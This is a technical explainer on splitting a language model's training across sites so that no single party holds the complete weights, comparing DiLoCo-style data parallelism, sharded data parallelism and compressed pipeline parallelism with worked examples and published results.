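# Partitioning a training run so that no single site holds the complete model weights

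## What a training run stores and sends between machines

A large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Anyone with the complete weights and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or retrain it for other purposes. Developers usually train such a model in one data centre, or in a few that belong to the same company, and that company then has the complete weights. Several distant sites can also share one training run. (A site is a data centre or group of machines in one place, under one operator and within one government's reach.) In most shared runs, each site keeps a full copy of the model. In a few, the organisers use weight denial, which means dividing the model so that no single site has the complete weights.

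How practical that is depends mostly on how much data the parts have to exchange, which in turn depends on what happens in training.

### One training step

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, might have 32 layers and 8 billion weights, which is small by present standards. Software breaks the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a computation called the forward pass, the model turns each token into a row of, say, 4,096 numbers. Each layer multiplies these rows by its own weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes rows of the same length to the next layer. The values passed between layers are called activations. The forward pass ends after the last layer, when the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

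The loss measures how wrong those probabilities were. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives a loss of 4.6. The training program averages this over all the tokens.

The backward pass then computes how each weight should change to reduce the loss, working from the last layer to the first. Each layer receives a gradient that describes how its output should have differed. It uses this and its stored activations to compute a gradient for its weights, which stays with the layer, and a gradient for its input, which it sends to the layer below. Two parties can train one model without showing each other their parts of it, because a layer needs only activations from the layer below and gradients from the layer above, not any other layer's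 weights.

Finally, a program called the optimizer updates the weights. The common choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, scaled down to a small step, and also shrinks the weight very slightly. The model then processes the next batch of text.

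### What the machines store

For the 8-billion-weight model, a common recipe gives these sizes:

| What | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in 16-bit form | 2 bytes per weight | 16 GB |
| Gradients for the weights | 2 bytes per weight | 16 GB |
| Optimizer state (a more precise copy of the weights, plus the two averages) | 12 bytes per weight | 96 GB |
| Activations between two layers, for one sequence of 4,096 tokens | 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 34 MB |
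| Checkpoint | the optimizer state, saved to disk | 96 GB |

The activations inside the layers, which are kept for the backward pass, add a good deal more, often gigabytes per sequence. Many systems discard most of them and recompute them later. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training over the internet that does this for a whole block of layers at a time.

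Training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the training state, so that they can recover from hardware failures. Avraham and colleagues report that Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 processors and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Without a recent checkpoint, each interruption could have erased days of work. But a full checkpoint contains the complete weights, and a thief who only wants to run the model can discard everything else. For the small model, that leaves 16 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

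### Four ways of dividing the work

- Data parallelism gives each machine, or each group of machines, a full copy of the model and different text to train on. The copies exchange their weight gradients in an all-reduce, after which every participant holds the average and applies the same update.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a stage, meaning a block of consecutive layers. The machine sends activations on to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one, for every microbatch (a small group of sequences that go through the model together).
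- Tensor parallelism gives each machine a slice of the weights inside every layer. No machine can finish a layer alone, so they all exchange partial results several times per layer.
- Expert parallelism suits models in which some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Each machine holds some of the experts. It receives the activations of the tokens that need them and sends back the results.

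Large runs combine these methods. The Llama 3 405B run used data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, plus a method for dividing long sequences. The DeepSeek-V3 run used no tensor parallelism and split the model's experts 64 ways.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message. More bandwidth shortens a large transfer but does not reduce latency.

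Training software assumes high bandwidth and low latency. According to Avraham and colleagues, machines inside a data centre exchange hundreds of gigabits per second with latencies of a few microseconds, and processors within the same server are faster still. Between ordinary internet connections, they estimate hundreds of megabits per second, with round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. That is about a thousandth of the bandwidth and at least several thousand times the delay. A well-funded operator can lease far better lines than a household has, but distance still sets a minimum delay. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres per second in glass fibre, so a message and its reply between sites 6,000 kilometres apart take at least 60 milliseconds.

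Engineers therefore put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, using tensor parallelism inside a server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across the remaining links. Even data parallelism is slow over a home connection, where Avraham and colleagues put a single exchange of gradients at tens of minutes, compared with under a second for a training step in a data centre. This problem led to methods such as DiLoCo, which let the copies of the model exchange data much less often.

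Data parallelism is the easiest scheme to use over long distances, but it works against weight denial because it leaves a full copy of the model at each site. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres in this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reproduces a passage from Google's report that describes splitting the model within each large cluster of chips and using data parallelism between clusters. A developer would need a reason to give up this convenient arrangement.

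### Why anyone would want weight denial

One reason to split a model's weights between sites is political. A government can seize the data centres on its territory, and a company can keep a model it has trained. If the model were important enough, other countries might refuse to join a project that left either the host government or the company able to run it alone.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has recently raised the same worry. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticises a plan for safety-minded AI companies to race ahead and then use their lead to make AI safe. He calls it a natural instinct to want all humanity to share a technology so important to prosperity. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) credits him with the idea of a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across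 jurisdictions. The article describes the idea in one sentence and does not explain how to train such a model.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note on how democracies might jointly build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, contains a more detailed plan for multinational custody. The project would have nine founding countries, with the United States holding 52% of the votes and half the data centres. It would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, "if technically feasible", and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would have to agree to decrypt them. The stated purpose is to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the model exists. However, the draft treaty in the appendix has no clause on dividing the weights, and the note does not specify how the data centres would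 share the training. This omission matters because encryption of this kind protects the weights only in storage. Ordinary processors calculate with unencrypted weights, so a site that trains or runs the whole model has the whole model while it does so.

Partners can share ownership of a model without splitting its weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also describes a joint project among allied states, and one of its options is to transfer the finished weights securely to licensed bodies in each participating country, which would increase the number of complete copies.

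*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes splitting the weights between two parties, but for using a model rather than training one. The model could answer only if both parties took part. An internationally monitored data centre might hold as little as a single layer. The report rates the feasibility as medium, one to five years away, provided the other party cannot work out the missing weights or train a substitute for them.

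The clearest account of splitting a model during training is *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which examines whether two parties can train a model such that each must consent to every forward and backward pass. Its example is pipeline parallelism with two stages, in which Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer and sends Bob the activations. Bob finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, runs the backward pass through his layers and returns the gradients to Alice, who completes the step.

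The alternatives to model splitting were cryptographic. According to estimates cited by Martic and colleagues (2018), homomorphic encryption, which calculates on encrypted numbers, multiplied the computation required more than a thousandfold, and secure multiparty computation, which spreads each number over several parties, multiplied it more than 24-fold. Splitting the layers adds very little computation but gives weaker protection, since a party with most of the model might retrain the missing part for a fraction of the original training cost. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed model splitting as an open problem with relatively little prior work.

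The components exist in separate proposals, but none of these proposals describes a multinational run in which each country holds only its own part of the model throughout training.

The other reason for weight denial is money. Pluralis Research, founded by Alexander Long, wants people to lend their processors to a common training run and earn a share of what the model later brings in. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) argues that volunteers alone will never supply enough computing power for the most advanced models, so contributors must be able to profit. They cannot profit if someone copies the model and serves it more cheaply or uses it in private. He therefore proposes that no participant should ever be able to obtain the full weights. The company built Agora on this principle and used it to train Pluralis-8B in a public run with 330 contributor machines.

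The political and commercial designs differ on who can stop the model. Alice can halt everything by withdrawing her layer, and a government would presumably want the same veto. Pluralis instead needs many contributors to hold copies of each stage, so that training continues when any one of them leaves. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) calls the resulting danger the "No-Off Problem", meaning that nobody acting alone can halt a collectively trained model. The paper nonetheless argues that transparency and distributed governance would make such models less risky overall than today's centralised ones. Splitting the weights does not settle whether that is true, because the judgement is as much about politics as about engineering.

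### Three grades of weight denial

"Nobody has the whole model" can mean several things, and the differences matter in practice.

1. No single machine holds the complete weights. Very large models reach this grade by necessity: at two bytes per weight Llama 3 405B takes up 810 GB, and the processors that Meta used have 80 GB each. It denies nothing to the company that owns the building.
2. No single site holds the complete weights at any moment. This grade concerns the live run. Someone who seized one data centre in the middle of training would get some of the layers, or a slice of each, and would still lack the rest.
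3. No party can assemble the complete weights over time, checkpoints included. A party can be a state, a company, a contributor or the organiser of the run. It might control several sites, serve one stage this week and another the next, or own the storage to which every stage sends its checkpoints.

A run can reach grade 2 but fail grade 3 without any break-in, for instance if an organiser backs up all the stages to one account. Pluralis's business plan needs grade 3 because a single leaked copy would be enough to undercut the contributors. Forethought's plan also needs it, because the country it seeks to restrain would host half the data centres. If those sites together held every layer, splitting the model across sites would not restrain that country.

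## Training with a full copy at every site

Training runs that keep a full copy of the model at each site often use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a form of data parallelism, or one of its descendants. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the method in 2023, and companies that pool computers over the internet soon adopted it.

### The case for full copies

Thousands of processors are hard to house and wire together in one place. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) suggest in *DiLoCo* that it may be easier to find several smaller clusters and accept poor connections between them. A site with a full copy can train alone for minutes before it needs to exchange data with the others, whereas standard methods do so every few hundred milliseconds. The sites can also use different kinds of processor.

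Losing a site does little harm because the remaining sites still have working models and can continue training. When the site returns, it downloads the current weights and rejoins. By contrast, either party in a two-stage split can halt the run by withdrawing its layers, so partners who distrust each other might prefer full copies.

The method also needs little new engineering, because each site runs ordinary training software on its own machines, adding only an occasional exchange with the other sites. Prime Intellect, a start-up that organises training over the internet, used DiLoCo for its INTELLECT-1 run and let machines join and leave partway through.

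Covenant AI used a descendant of DiLoCo to train Covenant-72B. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) object that only organisations able to pay for tightly connected data centres can train the largest models, and they want anyone with suitable hardware to be able to contribute. Full copies of the model help them check contributions from strangers. A program called a validator applies a contributor's update to its own copy and measures whether the loss falls. If the loss falls more on randomly chosen text than on the text assigned to that contributor, the contributor gets a negative score, which discourages people from submitting someone else's work.

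### How DiLoCo works

Training proceeds in rounds. All sites start a round with the same weights, θ.

1. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text, normally with AdamW. These are the inner steps, and H is often between 30 and 500.
2. Site m now has weights θₘ, and it subtracts them from the starting weights: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The M sites average their differences in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
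4. A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. It keeps a running total v, called the momentum, which starts at zero:
   - v ← μv + Δ
   - θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)
5. Every site replaces its weights with the new θ and begins the next round.

Douillard and colleagues settled on η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Setting η = 1 and μ = 0 would average the sites' weights, which is the older method of federated averaging, but they found that this trained a worse model. Momentum helps because it keeps the weights moving in a direction common to the sites' updates over several rounds.

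Suppose there are two sites, A and B, and the model has a single weight, which starts at 1.000.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weight at the start | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| A's weight after H steps | 0.900 | 0.834 |
| B's weight after H steps | 0.940 | 0.914 |
| Differences, A and B | 0.100 and 0.060 | 0.060 and −0.020 |
| Average difference Δ | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Momentum v | 0.080 | 0.9 × 0.080 + 0.020 = 0.092 |
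| Outer step, 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9v) | 0.106 | 0.072 |
| New shared weight | 0.894 | 0.822 |

In the first round, both sites lower the weight, and momentum lowers it further than either site did. In the second round, one site raises the weight and the other lowers it, so their changes average to a small amount, but momentum from the first round keeps the weight falling.

A real site does the same for billions of weights. It keeps its AdamW averages and sends one number per weight every H steps. Ordinary data parallelism sends that much at every step, so this cuts traffic by a factor of H.

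### The 2023 experiments

The original tests used small models, with 60 to 400 million weights. In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-weight model for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, then made eight copies and trained them with DiLoCo (H = 500) for another 64,000 steps. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on text the model had not seen, where lower perplexity is better.

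| Method after the first 24,000 steps | Compute and text used | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Batches eight times larger, gradients exchanged every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight copies | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed ordinary data parallelism while communicating 500 times less often. In the last row, a single copy that ran all the steps in sequence learned more than DiLoCo from the same amount of compute, but took eight times as long.

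The method also tolerated unreliable connections. When each site had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even though the sites were training on different kinds of text. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised it by 2.9%. Changing the number of copies during the run made little difference as long as the total compute stayed the same. However, the largest language models of the time were about a thousand times bigger than the ones tested, and the researchers noted that they had yet to try the method at larger scale.

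### What later versions changed

In the original method, the links sit idle for hundreds of steps, then every site sends a full set of differences at once and waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The sites exchange differences for a few layers at a time, in rotation. They keep training while the data travels, and blend the result into their current weights when it arrives. They also round each difference to a four-bit number before sending it.

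In a test with two copies of a 1-billion-weight model, Streaming DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism both reached a loss of 2.45 after 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes of data, while ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418. Rounding to four bits did no measurable harm.

Streaming DiLoCo lets an exchange take as long as a few training steps, and *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) extends this to a whole round. In a test on a 500-million-weight model, simply having each site apply the previous round's average, which is out of date, raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01. The eager version instead combines each site's own latest difference with the other sites' differences from the round before. On a 1-billion-weight model, this almost eliminated the increase in loss, reaching 2.46 after 250 billion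 tokens. The copies never become exactly equal under this scheme, and periodically averaging them brought no benefit.

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, which makes 896 bits per block. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. The site keeps the unsent remainder in a buffer, shrinks the buffer by 5% each round and adds it to the next set of changes, so a small change that persists will eventually be large enough to send.

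NoLoCo (2025) removes the all-reduce. Each copy averages its weights with one randomly chosen partner at a time, and repeated pairings keep the weights close across copies without all the copies ever having to wait for one another.

The main successor so far in 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), also removes the need to wait, but does so with a central synchroniser that holds the shared weights. The model is split into 24 fragments, and at each step the synchroniser collects one fragment from whichever copies are ready, updates it and sends it back. It can proceed with a single copy, but waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, and it gives more weight to copies that have processed more text. In a test with processors of different speeds, average scores on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the synchroniser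 never waited, and recovered to 37.0 when it waited briefly.

Decoupled DiLoCo was designed mainly to withstand hardware failure. In a simulated run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed somewhere every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism used 58% of the available machine time for useful training, even with software that drops broken machines and continues, while Decoupled DiLoCo with eight copies of the model used 88%. A 5-billion-weight model trained under these simulated failures scored about the same with either method, averaging 69.8 on text tasks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 with data parallelism.

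A later variant, *HeLoCo* (2026), is designed for sites with unequal hardware and different data. Two others, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) and *LACCO* (2026), are meant to reduce the time that machines lose to communication.

### How much quality extra copies cost

In the 2023 tests, adding copies improved the model up to a point, but each new copy brought its own compute and text. A fairer comparison divides a fixed amount of text among more copies. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, did this for models from 35 million to 10 billion weights, with an exchange every 30 steps. They tuned the settings separately for each combination up to 2.4 billion weights and predicted them by formula above that. These are some of the losses they measured:

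| Model size | Ordinary data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

With one copy, there is no other site to exchange with, but the site still applies the momentum update to its own progress every 30 steps, and this alone slightly improves on ordinary training. Each doubling of the number of copies after that usually makes the model a little worse.

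The differences look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with scale that a small increase can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results allows a rough check. For N weights and M copies, it puts the loss at

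L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Eight copies therefore raise the loss by a factor of 8^0.0116, or 2.4%. Offsetting that increase would take a model with about 1.28 times as many weights. The experiments used 20 tokens of text per weight, so compute grows with the square of model size and would rise by a factor of about 1.6. The same calculation on the measured losses alone gives a compute factor of about 2.2 at 35 million weights and 1.3 at 2.4 billion. Epoch's 1.5 is a reasonable middle estimate, though probably a little pessimistic for larger models.

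It is less clear whether the penalty keeps shrinking. Charles and colleagues emphasise that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. This holds up to 2.4 billion weights, but with four copies the gap was about 0.3% at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion weights. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that eight copies matched data parallelism on standard benchmarks at up to 9 billion weights, though benchmark scores are noisier than loss and could hide a difference this small.

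Epoch also extends the trend to 10,000 copies, where the penalty would be a factor of six. No controlled experiment cited here used close to that many copies. A joint project between governments would have a handful of sites, so the relevant results are those for two to eight copies, where the loss of quality is not a major obstacle.

### Why every site ends up with the weights

None of these methods provides weight denial, because a site has to run its text forward and backward through every layer H times to compute Δₘ. Unless the hardware hides the computation from its operator, the operator can copy the weights to a disk at any time.

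The variants reduce what crosses the network without changing what each site stores. Streaming DiLoCo sends a few layers at a time between sites that already have all the layers. SparseLoCo sends under 2% of the differences, and every participant uses them to update a complete model. DiLoCo needs more storage than ordinary data parallelism because each site keeps two full sets of weights: the shared ones from the last exchange and the ones it is currently training. Decoupled DiLoCo also keeps a set at the synchroniser.

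A site that trains only some layers and freezes the rest still needs the frozen layers, because its text has to pass through them. Freezing also wastes most of the training. When Douillard and colleagues (2025) froze the 15 layers of an 18-layer model that were not due for exchange, the loss rose from 2.67 to 3.21.

### Sharded data parallelism

One kind of data parallelism stores the model in pieces, and people could easily mistake it for weight denial. Engineers know it as ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), from Microsoft, or FSDP (fully sharded data parallelism), from Meta. Both save memory by dividing among machines what ordinary data parallelism copies to every machine. ZeRO's milder settings divide only the optimizer state and gradients, so every machine still holds all the weights. ZeRO's strongest setting and standard FSDP divide the weights too.

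Take the 8-billion-weight model with its 16 GB of weights, and suppose that eight sites each store an eighth, or 2 GB. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Before the first layer runs, every site fetches the seven eighths of that layer that it lacks.
2. Each site runs the complete layer on its own text, then deletes the borrowed parts.
3. The sites repeat this for all 32 layers, and fetch the layers again, in reverse order, for the backward pass.
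4. They average the gradients, and each site updates its own eighth of the weights.

During the forward pass alone, each site receives the 14 GB of weights it lacks. If its operator changes the software to save each layer instead of deleting it, the site has the complete weights after one forward pass. The saved layers all belong to the same version of the model because no weight changes until the step ends.

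An outsider who seized one site and froze its machines would find only the site's stored share of the weights and whatever layers were in memory, so the arrangement could literally meet grade 2. It offers no protection against the site's own operator, the party a multinational project would worry about. Weight denial requires the weights to stay in place while activations travel between sites, but sharded data parallelism sends the weights between sites and keeps the activations local.

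None of these experiments spread the shards across sites, because fetching every layer twice per step would cancel DiLoCo's reduction in communication. Lidin and colleagues used FSDP only among each Covenant-72B participant's own processors, and the DiLoCo researchers who used FSDP also kept it within each copy of the model.

Most of the developers had no reason to withhold the weights from their sites. Covenant AI released its intermediate and final checkpoints under a licence that lets anyone use them, and Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1. Google's researchers were developing methods for Google, which owns its data centres and would have the finished model wherever it trained it.

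## Splitting the model by layers across sites

Pipeline parallelism between sites can provide weight denial, because each site trains only its own stages.

### The case for pipelines between sites

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train large models on spare cloud machines, which cost between a tenth and half as much as dedicated ones but can become unavailable without notice. Most earlier methods that tolerated such machines gave each one a full copy of the model, so the smallest machine limited the model's size. A pipeline divides the model's layers among the machines, so none of them has to hold the whole model. Pluralis built on this work, partly for the same reason and partly to prevent its contributors from obtaining the complete weights.

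The traffic also grows more slowly, because the size of the activations at a boundary depends on the model's width and the amount of text but not on the number of layers. In the 8-billion-weight example, one sequence produces 34 MB at a boundary whether the stage behind it has one layer or ten. If several machines hold copies of a stage, they have to synchronize only that stage's weights.

The drawback is that the sites have to communicate for every microbatch, not every few hundred steps as in DiLoCo, so a slow link holds up training immediately.

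### One microbatch through four sites

Suppose sites A, B, C and D share the 8-billion-weight model, with eight layers each. Site A also has the embedding table, which turns each token into its first row of numbers, and site D has the output layer, which turns the last activations into probabilities. A microbatch of one 4,096-token sequence takes this route:

1. A looks up the tokens, runs layers 1 to 8 and sends the activations (34 MB) to B.
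2. B runs layers 9 to 16 and sends its activations to C, which runs layers 17 to 24 and sends its own to D.
3. D runs layers 25 to 32 and the output layer, compares the probabilities with the tokens that came next, and computes the loss.
4. D runs the backward pass through its layers. It keeps the gradients for its own weights and sends C the gradient for the activations that C supplied, which is another 34 MB.
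5. C does the same and passes a gradient to B, and B passes one to A.
6. After an agreed number of microbatches, each site updates its own weights with its own optimizer.

A needs the text as input and D needs it to compute the loss, but B and C can run their layers without it.

### Idle time

With only one microbatch in the pipeline, three of the four sites are always idle. To reduce this, A starts a second microbatch as soon as it has sent off the first, then a third, and so on. Some sites are still idle at the start of each update, before the first microbatch reaches D, and at the end, while the last gradients travel back to A. Engineers call this idle time the bubble.

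If every stage takes the same time and messages arrive instantly, then with P stages and M microbatches per update, each site is idle for this share of the time:

(P − 1) / (M + P − 1)

| Microbatches per update | Idle time with four sites |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 16 | 16% |
| 64 | 4% |

Latency makes the bubble longer, but the delay is added once per update rather than once per microbatch. Suppose a stage takes one second to run the forward and backward passes for each microbatch, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. With 16 microbatches, idle time rises only from 15.8% to 17.1%. Low bandwidth is more serious. If sending a microbatch takes twice as long as computing it, the sites will be idle at least half the time, however many microbatches are in flight.

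Memory limits the number of microbatches, because a site must keep data from each forward pass until the matching gradient comes back. For Agora, Avraham and colleagues chose the number by adding microbatches until throughput stopped rising.

### SWARM

If each stage runs on a single machine, the pipeline stops when any machine fails and otherwise runs at the speed of the slowest. SWARM (2023) avoids this by assigning several machines to each stage and choosing a new route for every microbatch.

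Small programs called trainers, which hold no weights, choose the routes. A trainer tracks the total processing time it has assigned to each machine and sends the next microbatch to the one with the lowest total, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many microbatches. If a machine fails to respond, the trainer drops it for a few minutes and sends the microbatch to another machine with the same stage. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one working machine.

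Every 300 seconds, SWARM also compares the stages' queues and moves a machine from the least busy stage to the busiest, where it downloads that stage's weights. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of real machine arrivals and departures. Throughput averaged 96% of the best possible with these moves and 83% without them. In the last hour, the figures were 89% and 45%. However, a machine that moves has held the weights of two stages, so this works against weight denial unless machines move only within a site.

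In the main trial, 400 low-end cloud processors trained a 1-billion-weight model for about four weeks, sending activations and gradients as 8-bit numbers. The model learned about as well per step as one trained with ordinary data parallelism on 128 much faster processors. However, its design was unusual in that each of its three stages applied one layer's weights 16 times, so it needed as much computation as a 13-billion-weight model. In a separate speed test, this design processed 17.6 sequences per second, close to the estimated 19.2 for a perfect network. With standard layers, the same machines processed 8.8 out of a possible 19.3.

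### The square-cube law

Ryabinin and colleagues argue that pipelines become more practical as models grow. In their simplified version, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends the n² resulting numbers to the next stage. Doubling n multiplies the computation by eight but the communication by only four. They call this the square-cube law, after a principle in physics.

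A transformer layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights, and each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. In the forward pass, a stage with L layers therefore does about 24Ld² operations per token and sends d numbers, or 24Ld operations for every number sent. With eight layers and a width of 4,096, that is about 790,000 operations per number. Doubling either the width or the number of layers per stage doubles this ratio.

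Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with one layer per machine and 500-megabit links. The table shows how much of the time the processors were busy:

| Added round-trip latency | Width 768 | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 32% | 82% |
| 50 ms | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| 100 ms | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| 200 ms | 2% | 10% | 49% |

With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, which is typical between continents, the widest model, with layers the size of GPT-3's, still ran at a useful speed, but the narrowest hardly ran at all.

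They also compared SWARM with two alternatives on 16 machines. One was GPipe, a standard pipeline with fixed routes. The other gave every machine the whole model and kept most of it in ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor. These are the minutes each took to process 6,250 sequences with a four-layer model, first without and then with about 100 milliseconds of added latency:

| Method | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 |
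|---|---|---|
| SWARM | 44, then 48 | 168, then 187 |
| GPipe | 40, then 109 | 165, then 218 |
| Whole model on every machine | 34, then 34 | 273, then 273 |

SWARM tolerated latency far better than GPipe. But splitting the model into a pipeline outperformed keeping full copies only for the wider model, so the square-cube law is a reason to split very large models, not models in general.

The law also doesn't account for how fast the computation runs. A site with ten times the processing power produces ten times as many activations per second, so it needs ten times the bandwidth to send them. Dividing a model among more sites also reduces the computation done per transfer, because each site has fewer layers. Splitting by layers is easiest for a wide model on slow processors and much harder across an AI company's data centres.

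### Why ordinary compression fails

Methods such as SparseLoCo can compress weight updates heavily because a site can add whatever it leaves out of one message to a later one. This correction does not work for activations, because the next stage uses them immediately and the next microbatch contains different text.

The errors also build up from layer to layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, derive a limit on how far. Suppose that compression adds an error of at most e at each layer, and that a layer can magnify an error passing through it by a factor of at most ν. In a model with L layers, the error in the gradient that reaches layer l is then at most

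e × (ν^(L − l + 1) − 1) / (ν − 1)

With 32 layers and ν = 1.1, the limit at the first layer is about 200 times e. This is a worst case, since real errors may partly cancel, but the problem was still severe in practice. Ramasinghe and colleagues tried to compress the traffic of an 8-layer model a hundredfold, and none of the three usual methods could train it. These methods were sending only the largest values, approximating the activations with smaller matrices, and rounding. Rounding cannot reach a hundredfold because it can shrink a 16-bit number at most 16-fold, to one bit.

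Mild compression, such as SWARM's 8-bit messages, works but only halves the traffic. A run split across four sites would compress at only three boundaries rather than after every layer, so it might tolerate somewhat more error than these tests suggest.

### Subspace networks

Ramasinghe and colleagues avoid the errors by building a model whose activations fit into a smaller message to begin with. The method depends on the fact that a transformer layer does not replace the activations it receives but adds to them. Each layer has two parts, one that mixes in information from earlier tokens and one that processes each token separately. Both parts finish by multiplying their result by a matrix called an output projection and adding the product to the running total. The activations at any point are therefore

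X = X₀ + H₁W₁ + H₂W₂ + …

where X₀ contains the embeddings of the tokens, each H is an intermediate result and each W is an output projection.

Every row of HW is a weighted sum of the rows of W. If the rows of all the output projections lie in the same k directions, everything the layers add to X₀ lies in those directions too. The method stores k directions as the columns of a matrix U, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and gives every output projection the form

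W = ZUᵀ

All layers share U, while each projection has its own Z, with k columns instead of d. To send activations to the next site:

1. The sender subtracts X₀, which leaves only what the layers have added.
2. It multiplies the remainder by U, which gives k numbers per token, and sends those.
3. The receiver multiplies them by Uᵀ and adds X₀ back.

The receiver recovers the activations exactly, apart from ordinary rounding. For example, suppose a model has width 3, with k = 1 and U = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A token has the embedding (1, 2, −1), and the layers so far have added (3, 0, 4), which is 5 times U, so its activations are (4, 2, 3). The sender subtracts the embedding, takes the dot product of (3, 0, 4) and U, and sends only the result, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The receiver multiplies 5 by U to recover (3, 0, 4), then adds the embedding to get (4, 2, 3).

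The later site sends gradients back in the same form. If the gradient for this token is (2, 7, 1), it sends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the earlier site rebuilds (1.2, 0, 1.6). The 7 is lost, but no trainable weight would have used it, because the earlier layers can change their output only along U.

The receiver must already have X₀ to add it back. Embeddings are too varied to fit into k directions, and Ramasinghe and colleagues found that forcing them to fit made the model worse. They therefore split the embedding table into a fixed part, which every site stores from the start, and a trainable part of the form EUᵀ, which is sent with everything else. Every site then needs to know which tokens it is processing. In an ordinary pipeline, B and C do not need this information.

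With a width of 4,096 and k = 40, the sites send about a hundredth as much. A 4,096-token sequence takes 0.33 MB per crossing instead of 34 MB.

The 2025 version stored each W at full size and kept its rows within the chosen directions. This required a modified AdamW for some matrices and a correction after every step for the others. It also shifted the directions slightly every 500 steps to follow the gradients, which improved the results. In Agora, Avraham and colleagues train Z directly, so W has the right form automatically and ordinary AdamW is enough.

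It is surprising that this works, since the layers of a model 4,096 numbers wide can pass each other only 40 numbers about each token, besides its identity. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that ordinary training leads to a similar restriction. They measured the stable rank of output projections, a rough count of how many directions a matrix uses, and saw it fall sharply as a 2-billion-weight model trained. Published models such as Llama and Qwen also have low stable rank. But stable rank barely counts weak directions, which may still matter, and low rank in each matrix does not mean that all the matrices use the same directions. Training restricted models and comparing them with ordinary ones gives better evidence.

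### Tests against uncompressed models

Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight model with 8 layers for 12 hours, once with compression over simulated 80-megabit links and once without compression over 100-gigabit links. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the model reached a perplexity of 23.01 with compression and 23.08 without it. The two runs had nearly the same speed, 592 and 603 tokens per second. Without compression, training over the 80-megabit links ran at only 36 tokens per second.

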